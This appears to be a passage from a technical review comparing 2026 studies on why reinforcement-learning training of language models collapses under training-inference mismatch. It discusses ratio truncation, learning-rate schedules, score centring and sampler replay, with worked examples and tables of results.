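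Zhang, Kim and colleagues justify the method with a theorem. Changing the probability p of an outcome by a small amount δ changes the whole distribution by a KL divergence of at least about

δ² / (2p(1 − p)).

For a change of 0.01 in p, the divergence is 0.0002 when p = 0.5 and 0.0026 when p = 0.98. But likely tokens have small gradients, so the theorem does not show that they cause large changes in the policy. In the earlier one-parameter example, a fixed small step in θ changes p in proportion to p(1 − p), so the resulting divergence is smallest when p is near 0 or 1. Zhang, Kim and colleagues reply that the Adam optimiser largely compensates for small gradients. However, Adam rescales the combined gradient for each parameter, not each token's contribution to it.

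Their experiments support the method better than the theorem does. When they dropped the same share of responses at random, training collapsed within 100 steps. It also collapsed when they dropped only likely responses with positive advantages. Stability therefore depended on also dropping likely responses with negative advantages. These responses may contain many correct steps, and training would penalise those steps along with the mistake.

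### The learning rate

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat collapse as an optimisation problem. They trained two dense models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, with one update per batch. The smaller model collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. Its gradient norm also increased, although one would expect it to shrink as the model learns the training problems.

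Of several importance-sampling corrections tested next, only truncated token ratios prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it but ended with worse results than no correction. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low with the same software and number format, so the mismatch depends partly on how the updates change the model.

Their explanation is that progress per step is roughly proportional to the learning rate η, while the harm from gradient noise is proportional to η². Halving η therefore halves the progress but cuts this harm to a quarter. The calculation fits noise better than the consistent bias that Dong and colleagues blame, because the main effect of bias, like progress, is proportional to η. A feedback loop could still make a biased run sensitive to the learning rate.

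A low learning rate from the start would waste the early part of training, when updates are still safe. *Beyond Precision* therefore uses response length as a signal for when to lower the rate. Around step 100, the average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, well before the collapse. In longer responses, the mismatch accumulates over more tokens.

The proposed schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until the rate reaches a tenth of its initial value. The interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump in length.

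| Model | Jump in length | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 125 | Stable |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 204 | Stable, slightly better |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Step 110 | 250 | Later collapse |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 160 | Best of three intervals |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Step 90 | 204 | AIME 2024 accuracy declined |

The factor of 1.8 comes from only these two models. A lower learning rate also changes the model less over the same number of steps, so the schedule may have delayed a collapse that would appear in a longer run.

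Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested FP16, a 16-bit number format that is more precise than the usual BF16. Earlier work had recommended FP16 for reducing mismatch. Training still collapsed with FP16, but the learning-rate schedule stabilised it.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because the two groups removed different ratios, so their results can both be right. Zheng and colleagues removed the correction for mismatch, while Zhang, Kim and colleagues removed the correction for staleness. In the second group's GRPO runs, the training software recomputed the old probabilities, so the ratio never included mismatch. Staleness was also small, since there were only two updates per batch.

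The same detail casts doubt on their explanation that GRPO collapsed with one update per batch because clipping was absent. Clipping was also inactive in MiniRL with one update per batch and absent from REINFORCE with VeXact, yet both trained stably. MiniRL corrected for mismatch and VeXact removed it, whereas the GRPO runs did neither. Uncorrected mismatch may therefore have caused the collapse. Running the same GRPO experiment with VeXact would test this.

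Mismatch is usually smaller and grows more slowly in dense models, so omitting a correction may do little harm in a short run. In mixture-of-experts models, even the exact correction can cause problems. Yu and colleagues calculated a bound on the squared error of the gradient estimate for one such model after reinforcement learning. With exact token ratios, the bound was more than 20 times the corresponding figure without correction, because a few tokens had very large ratios.

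They therefore truncate the ratios, with a limit that depends on the token's probability p in the training software. If the two programs' odds for a token differ by a factor of e^ε, the mismatch ratio is

p + (1 − p)e^ε.

With a fixed limit of 2 on the probability ratio, truncation starts when the odds differ by a factor of 3 for a token with p = 0.5, but only at a factor of 101 for one with p = 0.99. Yu and colleagues instead apply the same limit to the odds factor, e^ε, for nearly all tokens, so that confident tokens can also be truncated. This gave the highest average accuracy on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested.

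Run length and the severity of the mismatch explain some of the remaining differences. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with 8-bit inference and no correction, and the run stayed stable for 800 steps. The table compares this run with the others that did not correct for mismatch.

| Experiment | Model | Updates per batch | Outcome |
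|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 30B, mixture of experts | 1 | Rapid collapse |
| VeXact's comparison with vLLM | 30B, mixture of experts | 1 | Decline after step 280 |
| Marek and Ryabinin | 30B, mixture of experts | 1 | Stable for 800 steps |
| *Beyond Precision* | 4B, dense | 1 | Collapse near step 300 |
| Zhang, Kim and colleagues | 3B, dense | 1 | Collapse within 800 steps |
| Zhang, Kim and colleagues | 3B, dense | 2, with clipping | Stable for 500 steps |

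Zheng and colleagues obtained the opposite result to Marek and Ryabinin, although both groups used 8-bit inference with closely related models. Response length may explain the difference, since Zheng and colleagues allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens while Marek and Ryabinin used short ones. Marek and Ryabinin suggest that a small bias builds up over time, so a mild mismatch takes longer to cause a collapse. Neither group varied length alone to test these explanations.

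The evidence on clipping is partly contradictory. Two groups found that removing it destabilised training, while Dong and colleagues found that strengthening it made mismatch grow faster. Both can be true if moderate clipping works best, but nobody has compared no clipping, weak clipping and strong clipping in one set of runs. Truncating token ratios prevented collapse in *Beyond Precision* but not in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. Dong and colleagues also blame bias rather than noise, whereas the case for a lower learning rate rests mainly on noise being the problem.

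### Score centring

Marek and Ryabinin propose a specific source of bias and a way to remove it. As before, training should change nothing if every response earns a reward of 1. Suppose the training software gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, while the inference software gives them 0.6 and 0.4. As in the earlier examples, ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The average gradient is then

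0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1,

so training makes A more likely for no reason. Marek and Ryabinin call this effect drift. In general, the average update after a given text is

E[R ∇log π] = E[R] E[∇log π] + Cov(R, ∇log π),

where the averages run over text from the inference software. The first term is drift, and the second is the useful signal about which tokens lead to higher rewards.

When the average reward is positive, drift pulls the training software's probabilities towards those of the inference software. This would do little harm if the inference software's probabilities stayed fixed, but they change whenever it receives new parameters. If the two programs' log-odds differ by a constant amount, then by the time the training software gives A a probability of 0.6, the inference software gives it 0.69. Subtracting the group mean from the rewards reduces drift but does not remove it, because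 the expected advantage is positive after a promising start and negative after a mistake.

Score centring subtracts the average of ∇log π under the inference software's distribution, which is 0.1 in the example. The gradients for A and B become 0.4 and −0.6, so their average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Han and Hu's centring of weighted gradients follows the same principle. The inference software stores the probabilities of its 128 most likely tokens, and the training software's distribution supplies the rest. This added less than 1% to the training time.

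Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe so that they could compare methods in short runs. They used 4-bit precision for the inference software's cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. With 8-bit floating-point numbers elsewhere, training without a correction collapsed within 200 steps, while score centring reached 52% accuracy on the training problems and truncated token ratios reached 51%. When integers replaced the floating-point numbers, score centring reached 30%, truncated ratios 12%, and every other method ended below 5%.

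In another test, they added a fixed random offset to the inference software's parameters. Truncated ratios kept training stable with the smallest offset but failed around step 180 with a larger one and around step 40 with the largest. These times are consistent with drift that accumulates faster when the mismatch is larger.

PPO's and DAPO's clipping kept training stable when the inference software received new parameters only every 64 steps, but not when it used 8-bit integers. This helps explain the disagreement about clipping, because clipping can limit the effects of staleness without correcting numerical mismatch. Under staleness, score centring worked best when combined with truncated or masked ratios, because on its own it removes drift but still measures the useful signal on the older policy's responses.

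Marek and Ryabinin found that removing drift can prevent collapse when mismatch is severe, and they conclude that drift is the cause of the instability. They did not test ordinary 16-bit inference over long runs, so their results do not establish that drift also causes the slower collapses seen there.

### Sampler replay

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, argue that training should improve the model as it runs in the inference software, since this is the version people will use. The inference software cannot compute gradients, so they use the training software to approximate its gradient. Their method records the results of each layer in the inference software, along with the logits and the choice of experts. The training software then replaces its own result h_train with

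h_train + (h_infer − h_train),

and treats the part in brackets as a constant when it computes the gradient. The value is therefore the inference software's, while the gradient passes through the training software's operations.

Aghajohari and colleagues prove that replaying only the logits is equivalent to score centring over the full vocabulary. In the example above, replay gives A and B their recorded probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the gradients again become 0.4 and −0.6. Rollout routing replay is another special case, in which the training software reuses only the choice of experts.

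Replaying the layers as well helped in several experiments with severe mismatch. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen3-0.6B-Base learned grade-school mathematics under sampler replay, but its training collapsed under score centring, with or without truncated ratios. After 600 steps of training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 55.9% with a weighted version of sampler replay and 45.6% with score centring.

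These results suggest that training failure has causes besides drift in the output probabilities. Score centring removes that drift but still computes the gradient from the training software's internal values. If those values differ too much from the inference software's, the update can point in the wrong direction for the model that generates the responses. The VeXact finding that many token probabilities moved the wrong way fits this explanation.

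Replay alone does not always prevent collapse either. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, sampler replay collapsed unless tokens were weighted. The weighting reduces a token's contribution as the two programs' internal values diverge, and ignores the token when the difference exceeds a threshold. With it, the model reached the same final reward as with score centring, but more slowly. The test was extreme, with responses limited to 1,024 tokens and numerical precision so low that the starting model's accuracy fell from 37% to 4%.

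In the same test, adding truncated ratios to score centring stopped the model from learning, and it slowed learning on Sokoban and competition mathematics. Marek and Ryabinin had found this combination to be among the best methods, and the reason for the difference is not clear from the two sets of experiments.
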